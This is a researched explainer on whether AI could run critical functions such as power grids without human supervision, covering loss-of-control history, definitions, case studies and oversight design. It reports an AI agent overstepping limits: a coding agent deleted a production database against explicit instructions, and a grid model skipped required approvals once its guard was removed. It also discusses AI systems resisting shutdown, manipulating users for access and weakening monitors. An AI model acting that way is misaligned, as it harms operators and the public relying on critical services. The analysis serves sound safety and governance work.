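# Whether AI Could Take Over Critical Functions Without Human Supervision, and How to Judge the Threat of Loss of Control

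## What the claim says and where it came from

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It matters most when the system helps run a critical function, an activity whose failure quickly endangers many people, such as operating a power grid, payment system, hospital or missile warning system. Mathematicians were already arguing about the possibility in the 1950s, and by 2025 it had entered law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a new Californian law that requires developers of the most advanced models to identify and report such incidents.

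The claim is that a machine that can draw on millions of facts could run critical functions without human supervision. This might bring very great benefits, but also very great destruction if the machine turned to ends nobody wanted. On this view, people are protected because they control the electricity the machine needs to run.

That short argument conflates several things, starting with knowledge and authority. A model that has learned every manual on grid operation still cannot open a circuit breaker unless somebody connects it to the breaker or it finds a way to gain access itself. It lacks command and control, meaning the authority to give orders within a function and the sensors, communications and machinery that carry them out. A chatbot that only answers questions has none of this, but an AI agent may have some, because an agent is an AI model that someone has set up to pursue a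 task over many steps using software tools, with little or no human input between steps.

In this claim, "unsupervised" means that the human is out of the loop, with nobody playing any part while the system runs. Engineers distinguish this from having a human in the loop, who must approve each action, or on the loop, who watches and can step in. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it comes close to being out of the loop. Cutting the power supply is one kind of kill switch, a term that covers any prepared means of stopping an AI system, including a software command.

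### Four conditions for a catastrophe

For the destructive outcome to happen, four things must be true of the same system at the same time:

1. The AI is able to run the function, or at least to operate enough of it to do great harm.
2. It has access to the function, or authority over it.
3. It acts against what people want.
4. People cannot stop it in time.

The catastrophe happens only if all of these conditions hold. A highly capable model with no connection to the grid cannot black out a city, and a connected model that misbehaves does limited damage if an operator can disconnect it within seconds.

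The access condition is the one an operator can settle today. Stix and colleagues separate a system's internal factors (its capabilities and tendencies) from external ones, and base their advice on the external factors because researchers still understand the internal ones poorly. They divide the external factors into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the job the system does and the setting in which it does it. Affordances are the means of affecting the world that the setting offers, such as an internet connection. Permissions determine which of those means the system may use. For instance, an agent may be allowed to read a control room's data but not change it. An operator can remove a permission without first finding out what the model would have done with it.

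The phrase "acts against what people want" has to cover both misalignment and malfunction. Misalignment, the usual fear, is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Stix and colleagues argue that ordinary malfunction would remain a possible trigger even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because nobody can guarantee in advance that a complex system will never break. They call a society "vulnerable" once its AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capability that a single trigger of either kind would be enough to cause a loss of control. On that view, a grid operator who is sure that a model is aligned still has to consider whether it could malfunction.

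Since all four conditions must hold together, a catastrophe can be no more likely than the least likely of them. Its probability is the product of each condition's probability given that the earlier ones hold. These probabilities may be much higher than those of the conditions taken alone, because the conditions are plainly related. Owners have more reason to give authority to a more able system, and greater ability may also make the system harder to stop. Someone who ignores these links and gives each condition even odds would multiply one half by itself four times and get about 6%, which may be much too low.

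### Control that an AI seizes and control that people hand over

An AI could come to control a critical function in two ways. It could take control by breaking into systems or working around the people who are supposed to restrain it, or people could hand over control one task at a time because it does the work more cheaply or faster.

Several writers have drawn this distinction under different names. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes losing control *of* AI, when a system bypasses its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when humans gradually cede their agency. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls loss of control active when the AI undermines human control and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors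 Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between two ways AI could enter critical systems. People may deliberately install a highly capable model in a power grid, a financial system or nuclear command and later lose control of it, or the AI may spread through such systems in pursuit of its own aims.

The fear that people would hand over important decisions to computers dates back to at least 1964. In the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), whether computers might get the upper hand. Wiener said that there was such a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* feature, Burck (1964) listed among the public's main fears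 that the computer's neat, clean decisions would lure people into giving up the important ones, including moral and social ones.

The two routes put different weight on the four conditions. Seizure requires a great deal of the AI, which must be capable enough to gain access nobody gave it and must be acting against people's wishes from the start. Handing over requires much less, because people provide the access themselves, for sensible reasons, while the system is behaving well. The question of stopping it comes up only later, when the function may no longer run without it. Cutting the power to an intruder ends the attack, but if the system has been balancing the grid for ten years, cutting its power may also end the balancing.

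Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate the second route with the Soviet Union. Citizens who had supported the Bolsheviks' promises gradually gave up property and free speech to the party. The resulting system then behaved in ways that no participant fully controlled, and its leaders maintained it mainly for its own sake. The comparison illustrates the order of events well, since people surrendered control first and became helpless later. It is weaker as evidence about machines, because a ruling party consists of people who already want power, and whether an AI system would want power is disputed.

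### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The warning began in fiction, and computer scientists later took it up. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces it to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920.

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast a short lecture by Alan Turing on whether computers can think. The script survives in the archives of King's College, Cambridge (*I've re-recorded Alan Turing's "Can Computers Think?" radio broadcasts*, The Aperiodical, 2018). *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reprints the passage in which Turing compares machine and human intelligence. He reasoned that if a machine can think, it might think better than people do. People might be able to keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but as a species they would still feel greatly humbled. Pigs or rats could in theory overtake humanity too, he said,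 but people don't worry about that. He thought the machine was a nearer prospect, "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another talk that year he went further, saying that machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another, and should be expected to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

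Commentators disagree about how seriously to take these remarks. Many have treated them as jokes or as the talk of an irresponsible scientist. Gonçalves reads them as satire aimed at intellectuals who guarded their standing, and argues that Turing thought the machines were a real possibility and hoped they would help to spread power more widely. If Gonçalves is right, the talk is poor evidence that Turing dreaded a catastrophe. The talk also gives little support for relying on a power switch. Turing introduced the switch with the words "even if we could", granting it for the sake of argument, and did not explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment.

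Nine years later, Wiener (1960) addressed that gap in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. He set out to refute the belief that people must always be able to intervene in a machine's operation because they made it. He argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but that this may happen long after the machine has finished its task. Similarly, a driver who senses danger too late will hit the wall even if the brakes work.

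Wiener then argued that being able to turn a machine off does not mean knowing when to do so. Human action depends on feedback. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but fall over, just as paralysed patients do, because they can no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, when a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His example is a bottle factory instructed to maximise production. The factory does not resist being switched off, but it may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

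Wiener also gave a military example in the same paper. A machine could not learn to fight a nuclear war from real experience, because enough of that experience would kill everyone, so it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. This led to Wiener's best-known advice, that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". He also saw a problem in principle with wanting machines to be both intelligent and subservient, as slave-owners had wanted their slaves to be, because he thought nobody could have both in full.

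Wiener cited IBM's checkers player as proof that machines had already outperformed their makers, because it could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer, Arthur Samuel, disagreed, and *Science* printed his refutation in September 1960. According to the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set.

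Samuel's own results are hard to reconcile with this. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that his program learned in 8 or 10 hours to play better than he did, starting from the rules, "a sense of direction", and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights nobody knew. The program found good weights that Samuel had not supplied. Burck records Samuel's answer, which was that the machine won through memory, accuracy and speed, performing in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. That is a fair account of checkers, but it concedes Wiener's point, because Wiener had said explicitly that a machine need only exceed human speed, not human intelligence, to escape control.

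Samuel had the better argument about will. The bottle factory wants nothing, and its ruinous output follows step by step from a person's order, which is what Samuel meant by a subsidiary intention. On this reading, the two men agree about the mechanism but differ about how worrying it is. Present-day theorists have extended the same reasoning to shutdown. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, a very capable system might try to preserve itself or acquire resources merely as a means to whatever end it has. Such a system could resist being switched off without any will in Samuel's sense.

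According to Burck, Samuel did allow one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also thought that any progress would come only through a better understanding of thought, and that control would grow with that understanding. This part of the refutation has aged worst, because AI systems became capable without that understanding coming first. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a device that strengthened its own connections after successful responses, was already working when Burck wrote, and today's leading models are its distant descendants. Developers train these models instead of writing out the rules they follow. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the resulting networks contain representations that their creators never intended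 and cannot easily detect.

Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. He conceded that computers had advanced far beyond what Wiener could have foreseen. Two decades without a disaster support Samuel's view, but only for the machines of that time, which followed written instructions and had little authority over anything.

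### Four definitions and one deleted database

In the modern successors to this argument, "loss of control" has meanings that differ enough to cause problems. Four current definitions are especially important. One is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act and requires developers to assess the risk. Another is in the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the views of a broad range of experts and whose 2025 edition Bengio led. The research organisation RAND wrote the third for a 2025 study of emergency preparedness, and the Institute for Security and Technology wrote the fourth for a scheme of early warning signs.

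In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database, although its user had explicitly told it to change nothing.

| Definition | What must be true | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Loss of control: the user could not reliably direct the agent |
| *International AI Safety Report* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No loss of control: regaining it was simple |
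| RAND | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Oversight failed, but one firm's data is hardly a catastrophe |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The system strays so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | Depends on whether the operator could still contain or undo the damage |

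The verdicts for the EU code and the *International AI Safety Report* come from Stix and colleagues; the other two follow from the definitions' wording. Because the definitions differ, one official may say that loss of control is already happening while another says it has never happened, and both may be right about the same event. The definitions also differ on whether harm is required. A grid controller that nobody could shut down, but went on balancing the grid perfectly, would fall under the EU code but not under RAND's definition until something went wrong. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is broader still, since it includes a system that merely behaves contrary to its instructions.

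The broad sense is the safer starting point for judging a real system, because it counts a failure as loss of control while people can still repair it. But it also covers everything from a minor inconvenience to the end of civilisation, so Stix and colleagues divide it into three grades. A *deviation*, such as the deleted database, causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, though people can still manage it, perhaps with great effort and expense. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

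The grades are based on two measures, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the AI from doing anything further and stopping the process it has already started. Cutting a computer's power keeps it from doing anything further, if no backup power takes over, but does not close a valve it has already opened.

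To place the boundaries, Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They put each cost on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100, and each tenfold increase in cost adds a little under 7 points. Deviation ends at a score of 62, or about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of a 2011 American government threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, more than twenty times that threshold. The literature's worked examples are therefore all disasters, and they omit the small failures that an operator is most likely to meet first.

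The scale is less precise than its formula suggests. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence. As a result, the scale cannot distinguish a severe but brief scenario from a severe and lasting one. They also excluded the gradual disempowerment of people because its outcome is too uncertain to estimate in dollars. The chart therefore omits much of the route in which people hand functions over to AI, including the case in which a function runs smoothly for years while the people who could have run it retire.

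## Judging whether AI can run a critical function

An AI system may contain a great deal of knowledge about a critical function and still be unable to run it. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense, and his staff wrote millions of facts and rules by hand. Cyc could draw conclusions from these, but they did not include current readings, such as the voltage at a particular substation. The expert systems of the 1980s were narrower. Their builders interviewed specialists and turned the answers into if-then rules for tasks such as diagnosing a fault. Usually a person typed in the symptoms, read the advice and then did the work. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) lists expert systems among the forms of AI in energy, where people have used AI for decades.

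Running something means closing a control loop, a cycle that repeats for as long as the function runs. On a power grid the loop has five steps:

1. Sense: collect readings of voltage, current and equipment status.
2. Estimate the state: combine those readings into a picture of the whole grid, including the parts without instruments.
3. Decide: choose an action, such as raising a generator's output.
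4. Act: send the command to the equipment.
5. Check: take new readings to see whether the action had the expected effect.

A thermostat closes such a loop with almost no knowledge, while an encyclopaedia does not close one despite all the information it holds. To judge a real system, it helps to identify who or what performs each step of the loop.

Unlike expert systems, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can read a work order in ordinary language, pick the software tool that the job needs and fill in its settings. An agent can repeat this over many steps. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports on a 2026 panel where a US national laboratory described its experience with these models. They had broad knowledge of power systems and wrote code well, but they had a limited grasp of formal grid models, invented classes of data and sometimes ignored instructions.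 *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a related weakness called action blindness, where an agent may issue a correctly formatted command to open a power line without taking into account that this will cut off part of the network. Designers of grid agents therefore tend to leave the physics calculations to conventional software and let the model choose which ones to run.

### From advice to direct control in Google's data centres

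Google's data centres are a well-documented case of an AI taking over the whole control loop. Keeping servers cool cheaply means adjusting pumps, chillers and cooling towers, whose effects depend on one another and on the weather. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes one set of networks that predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check whether a recommendation would stay within operating limits. In a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the building's overall energy overhead by 15%.

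At that stage operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. In the 2018 version, the AI was given control. Every five minutes it takes a snapshot of the cooling system, predicts the effect of different combinations of actions and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre, which carries it out.

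DeepMind gave the system eight safety mechanisms. The AI discards any action it is not confident about. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system then checks them again. If the AI breaches a limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also switch smoothly from AI control to the conventional rules at any time. This matters a great deal for loss of control because it means the cooling does not depend on the AI.

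Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, as the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. The fall from 40% in 2016 to 30% in 2018 does not mean that the AI got worse, because the two figures measure different things and the developer deliberately kept the later system within a narrower operating range. The 2016 figure was for all cooling energy in a test at one site, while the 2018 figure was for energy per unit of cooling, compared with past performance. Both figures come from the developer. Neither account reports how often the checks rejected an action or how often an operator stepped in, which would matter most for judging reliability.

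The gains elsewhere have been smaller. In 2022 DeepMind researchers reported savings of about 9% and 13% from live trials at two commercial sites. Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, is also working with Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, on software to improve the instructions that the control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. That work was still at the design stage when NESO described it in *The Volta programme*, which is undated.

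### Contests on simulated power grids

A bad cooling decision mostly wastes electricity, but a bad decision on a grid can cause failures that spread. A line that carries too much power for too long disconnects automatically, the power shifts to other lines, and those may disconnect in turn. The French transmission operator RTE set up the "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests to find out whether AI could prevent this. Most of the leading entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, so they needed a simulator to practise on. Several teams did well in the first contest, held in 2019. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) reports that this contest used a grid with only 14 nodes and gave no points to an agent that let the network fail.

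*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the much harder 2020 contest, in which each agent had to keep a simulated grid supplied for a week in five-minute steps, with more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. In the "robustness" track, an opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. In the "adaptability" track, the share of renewable energy varied. An agent scored 0 for a week if it did no better than doing nothing, and 80 if it completed the week without losing any supply.

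A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06, although its members had no expertise in power systems. The runner-up in the adaptability track used a simple expert system, an older kind of AI. It scored 49.32, within two points of the best learning program, by simulating actions from a list of 200 suitable ones before choosing one. The learning programs also relied on simulations, which all of the top ten teams in each track ran before acting.

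The organisers thought some of the winner's moves looked superhuman, but every agent failed in 9 of the 24 test weeks in the robustness track and 7 of the 24 in the adaptability track. Marot and colleagues concluded that the next step was AI assistants for human operators, and did not envisage a fully autonomous system.

Later research has not closed the gap. *RL2Grid* (2025) found that popular learning methods struggled even on a 14-node grid unless researchers added hand-written rules. With those rules, one method ran the grid successfully for long periods. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the difference between test cases and real grids as a significant challenge.

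### AI agents in working control rooms

By 2026 some agents had moved from simulators into control rooms, mostly to do the work that precedes a command. The California ISO runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Each day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing a day's outages takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. The ISO's *2025 Year in Review* describes a pilot that used large language models to help manage such requests. Khuhro reports that the resulting agents are now in daily use and analyse more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night.

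Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the software, gives the speed but no error rate. Human reviewers still see the evidence for each of the agents' recommendations and make the final decision, so the eight minutes cannot be compared directly with the 40 hours.

Chinese grid companies report similar uses, some of them closer to direct control of the grid. When a typhoon tripped equipment in Zhejiang province in July 2025, a human dispatcher handled the fault with help from an AI "virtual chief dispatcher", China Daily (2025) reports. In June 2026, the province's grid company began testing a reinforcement-learning dispatch agent in one county, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026).

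These cases are still exceptions. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of engineering task, and the best scored close to the maximum. But the tasks were compact and most of the checks were simplified, and Trashchenkov describes the use of such agents in the field as almost entirely experimental. Record-keeping is one obstacle. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards. Such a utility could not work out its own AI's error rate.

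In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) connected a language model to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid, a software copy fed with measurements from the real one. The model could use only approved tools. Separate software limited the number of steps in each run and required an operator to approve any action with side effects. The model completed the task in 93.7% of 590 runs and failed in about 37. Some tasks contained deliberately hostile inputs, so the completion rate might be higher in ordinary work.

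Because of the step limit, the result is weak evidence of how long an agent can work alone. As a rough extrapolation, if tasks failed independently at that rate, an agent would complete ten in a row about 52% of the time. The result also depends on the protective layer. When the researchers removed it, the same model carried out all 45 runs that should have needed approval without asking for it.

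### What autonomy offers

Operators accept these difficulties because the gains can be large, especially in speed. After a simulated fault in Shenzhen in 2025, an AI-driven system restored power in 17 seconds, which the local supply bureau called a 95% improvement on manual operation (China Daily, 2025). If that means 95% less time, people would have needed about six minutes. The Star's *China sends 0.1-second blackout recovery technology to protect power grids* (2026) reports that a system launched in 2022 restored supply in three seconds, where recovery used to take six to ten hours. The two comparisons involve very different kinds of manual repair, so neither gives a general figure for the time saved. Both show why full autonomy is tempting, since someone who had to read and approve each switching step could easily take 17 seconds just to do that.

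Autonomy also saves labour and fuel. At a large hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan, an AI model cut the time needed to forecast river flow and plan operations from 1–2 hours to about 10 minutes, and made the forecasts about 5% more accurate, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026).

Some of the benefit comes from decisions that people had not thought of. One of Google's operators was struck that the cooling system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which saved energy. Marot and colleagues thought that the best contest agents could teach operators about flexibility in their own grids. An operator can study ideas like these before using them, so this benefit does not require autonomy. The benefit of speed depends more on autonomy, because much of it is lost if the system has to wait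 for a person.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, that each is correct 99.9% of the time, and that its errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Then:

expected errors per day = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

chance of a day without an error = 0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

So an accuracy that would be outstanding in an exam produces about 365 errors a year. The system makes 3.65 million decisions in ten years, so expecting only one error requires an error rate of 1 in 3.65 million, or about 99.99997% accuracy. Even then, the chance of making no errors in those ten years is only about 37%. Raising it to 95% would require an error rate of about 1 in 71 million.

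Whether such rates are necessary depends on what an error does. The cooling system makes 288 decisions a day, so at 99.9% accuracy it would make a mistake about every three and a half days. That may be tolerable if the mistake wastes some electricity until the next reading five minutes later, but a single false alarm in a missile warning system could be disastrous.

It is also very hard to prove that a system is this reliable. Mylonas and colleagues checked 1,416 runs with four different models and found no breach of their safety rules. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the rules hold at least 99.8% of the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without an error rule out error rates above about 3/*n*. To show that an agent errs no more than once in 3.65 million decisions, an operator would need about 11 million decisions without an error, which would take 30 years at 1,000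 a day. A simulator could produce them much sooner, but the result would depend on how closely the simulator matches real conditions.

### Errors that a safety limit catches, and errors that come together

Since nobody can wait 30 years, engineers put limits around the agent and try to make its errors harmless. Rafy tested such a limit on a simulated 14-node grid. A random generator stood in for an agent misled by hostile text, and 421 of the 500 commands it proposed were unsafe. A check on the commands' format let all 421 through, while a check that calculated what each command would do to the grid blocked them all.

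The perfect score is limited evidence, as Rafy points out, because the check used the same grid model that had labelled the proposals safe or unsafe. Rafy therefore tested the check with deliberate errors in the model. When the actual loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When the real lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%. If an agent proposed one unsafe action a day, the check would let one through about every 18 days in the first case and about every three days in the second. A limit protects people only as well as it matches the equipment, though the rates would differ on a real grid because Rafy assigned the line ratings artificially.

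Limits work well for catching commands that would push a measured quantity past a known boundary, but they are much less useful against commands that stay within every boundary and serve the wrong purpose. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, could have passed any check on its machinery while bankrupting its owner. Checks on proposed actions also cannot catch an agent's failure to propose an action that was needed.

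The arithmetic above assumed that errors are independent, but real errors often share a cause, such as a faulty sensor, an out-of-date map of the network or weather unlike anything in the training data. An agent that averages one error a day might work perfectly for 99 days and make 100 errors on the next. Its chance of an error-free day would then be 99%, compared with 37% if errors were independent. But the bad day would be much more dangerous, because operators plan their grids mainly to survive the loss of one component at a time.

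Failures clustered this way in the 2020 contest. In the robustness track, almost all of the unfinished weeks fell in winter, when demand was high. In the adaptability track, the unfinished weeks had the larger shares of renewable energy. Some of those weeks may have been impossible for anyone to finish, but agents built by different teams tended to fail under the same conditions, so a second agent would have been a poor backup for the first.

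Safety checks have the same problem. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, argues that when a check relies on the same measurements and records as the agent, their agreement may only reflect a shared mistake. Before multiplying the agent's small failure rate by the check's to get a very small one, an operator has to show that the check has its own source of information about the grid.

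## Deciding how much a system may do alone, and checking that supervision works

An operator who cannot prove that an agent is reliable can still decide how much of the job to give it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed rating a system's autonomy separately for each of four stages of work, because a system may do nearly all of one stage and none of the next. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, which match the first four steps of the control loop.

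Engineers often use a ten-level scale for decisions and actions that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s. At levels 1 to 4, the computer at most offers suggestions. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and always reports afterwards. At level 8 it reports only if someone asks, and at level 9 only if it selects the event for reporting. At level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

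Google's 2016 cooling system would rate high for information gathering and analysis, about level 4 for decisions, and level 1 for action because staff adjusted the equipment themselves. Two years later, it would rate high on all four. The Californian grid agents do most of the gathering and analysis but only make recommendations.

Roughly, a human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at levels 6 and 7, and out of it from level 8. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for supervision, because at level 6 the system goes ahead if nobody responds, instead of waiting for approval as it does at level 5.

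### Matching the oversight to the harm

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match these positions to tasks in critical infrastructure. They add a fourth, human in command, in which people set the goals and limits and the AI works within them.

| Position of the human | What the human does | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing load within milliseconds; stopping electrical failures from spreading |
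| On the loop | Watches and can take over | Predictive maintenance; steady running |
| In the loop | Approves each high-impact action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| In command | Sets goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

Sharma and Pursiainen derived the table from earlier literature and technical standards, and they did not test it in a control room. They expect a real system to switch between the positions or to use several at once. An operator therefore has to choose a position for each action the system can take, and can do so by asking four questions:

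1. *How fast does the harm arrive?* If it arrives before a person could notice and respond, approval or a veto is useless, and the protection has to be automatic.
2. *Can anyone undo it?* A wasteful pump setting lasts until the next adjustment, but nobody can undo an electrocution. The harder an action is to reverse, the stronger the case for approval beforehand.
3. *How far does it spread?* An error that stays in one building needs less oversight than one that can shift power onto neighbouring lines.
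4. *What access does the job need?* Any access beyond that adds risk without helping with the task.

The answers can conflict when harm is both fast and permanent, since fast harm calls for automation and permanent harm calls for a person. For such cases, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process.

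When an agent restores power after a fault, equipment has to isolate the damaged section in a fraction of a second, so that step should be automatic. Re-energising a line could kill a repair crew working on it, so a person who can contact the crew should approve that step. The order in which districts get power back is easy to change, but it involves choosing between a hospital and a housing estate, so people should set the priorities in advance. The agent can still draw up the whole plan in seconds, which keeps much of the benefit of its speed.

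### Limits on access and permissions

For the fourth question, Stix and colleagues propose a series of checks. The owner first decides whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure is, and traces how a failure could spread through connected systems. For each affordance, the owner asks whether the task needs it and lists every action it would allow, including harmful ones. For example, an agent that schedules maintenance may need to look up equipment manuals, but a general web browser would also let it send data out. The owner then grants only the permissions the task requires, a long-established security rule called least privilege.

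Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. That is a good reason to put someone who does not work with the agent every day in charge of its permissions.

*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), calls the resulting arrangement *bounded deployment*. The owner limits the system's authority, its connections and how far an error's effects can spread, and keeps a way to reverse the system's actions.

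The official guidance for industrial sites is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they can fabricate plausible answers. It also tells owners to limit how much any AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

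CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI without giving it persistent access to the network. Such an AI can still give bad advice, but it cannot open a circuit breaker. Google's cooling AI does send commands back, but conventional controls can take over from it, which meets another of CISA's conditions. CISA wants owners to set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control, and to insist on contracts that let them disable AI features that suppliers build into equipment. Logs should also record the AI under its own identity so that investigators can tell its actions from a person's.

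The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limit on active control. The owner decides how much is too much and whether an established, simpler technology would do the job.

Even well-chosen limits can weaken once they are in place. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to coding agents inside a typical AI company. It identifies eight hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to serious losses if circumstances are bad enough. The hazards also apply well to other settings, and the right-hand column below shows them in a control room.

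| Hazard | Question for a control room |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | What could the agent do today that its job does not need? |
| People use its output without effective independent checks | Does the check on a switching plan have its own source of information? |
| Only automated filters stand between monitoring data and people | Can operators see the raw readings as well as the summary? |
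| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities | Did anyone retest them after the last model update? |
| The task goes beyond what the developers validated | Did the tests include this season's weather and demand? |
| The system works faster than people can detect and intervene | How long does it take to stop a bad command? |
| The system influences its own evaluation | Did the AI help to write the tests or records that people use to judge it? |
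| Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | Could the grid run tonight without the agent? |

For each hazard, Carlucci and colleagues specify how to prevent it, how to detect and correct it, and how to recover from any losses. For excess permissions, recovery includes removing any accounts the AI created and cancelling any credentials it obtained, because revoking the original permission would leave those in place.

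They also describe how several controls could weaken together without any of them failing. Staff might add exceptions to the permissions, remove alarms that have never caught anything and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent's output grows. Each change may be sensible, but all of them respond to the same pressure for productivity and reduce the margin of safety. In the companies' published safety frameworks, the researchers found a named authority for widening an AI's deployment but none for narrowing it. They worked from public documents, so they could not confirm that controls are weakening in this way or that nobody inside the companies has the authority to narrow a deployment.

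### Why rare intervention erodes skill

A person's approval is worth little if the person can no longer do the job, and Bainbridge argued that automation tends to cause this. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators with whatever the designers could not automate. In practice, the operators watch for faults and take over when something goes wrong, which are among the hardest parts of the work.

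Manual skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, but after years of watching an automatic system, the same operator may overshoot and have to keep correcting, as an inexperienced one does. The operator also has to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, which calls for more skill than usual.

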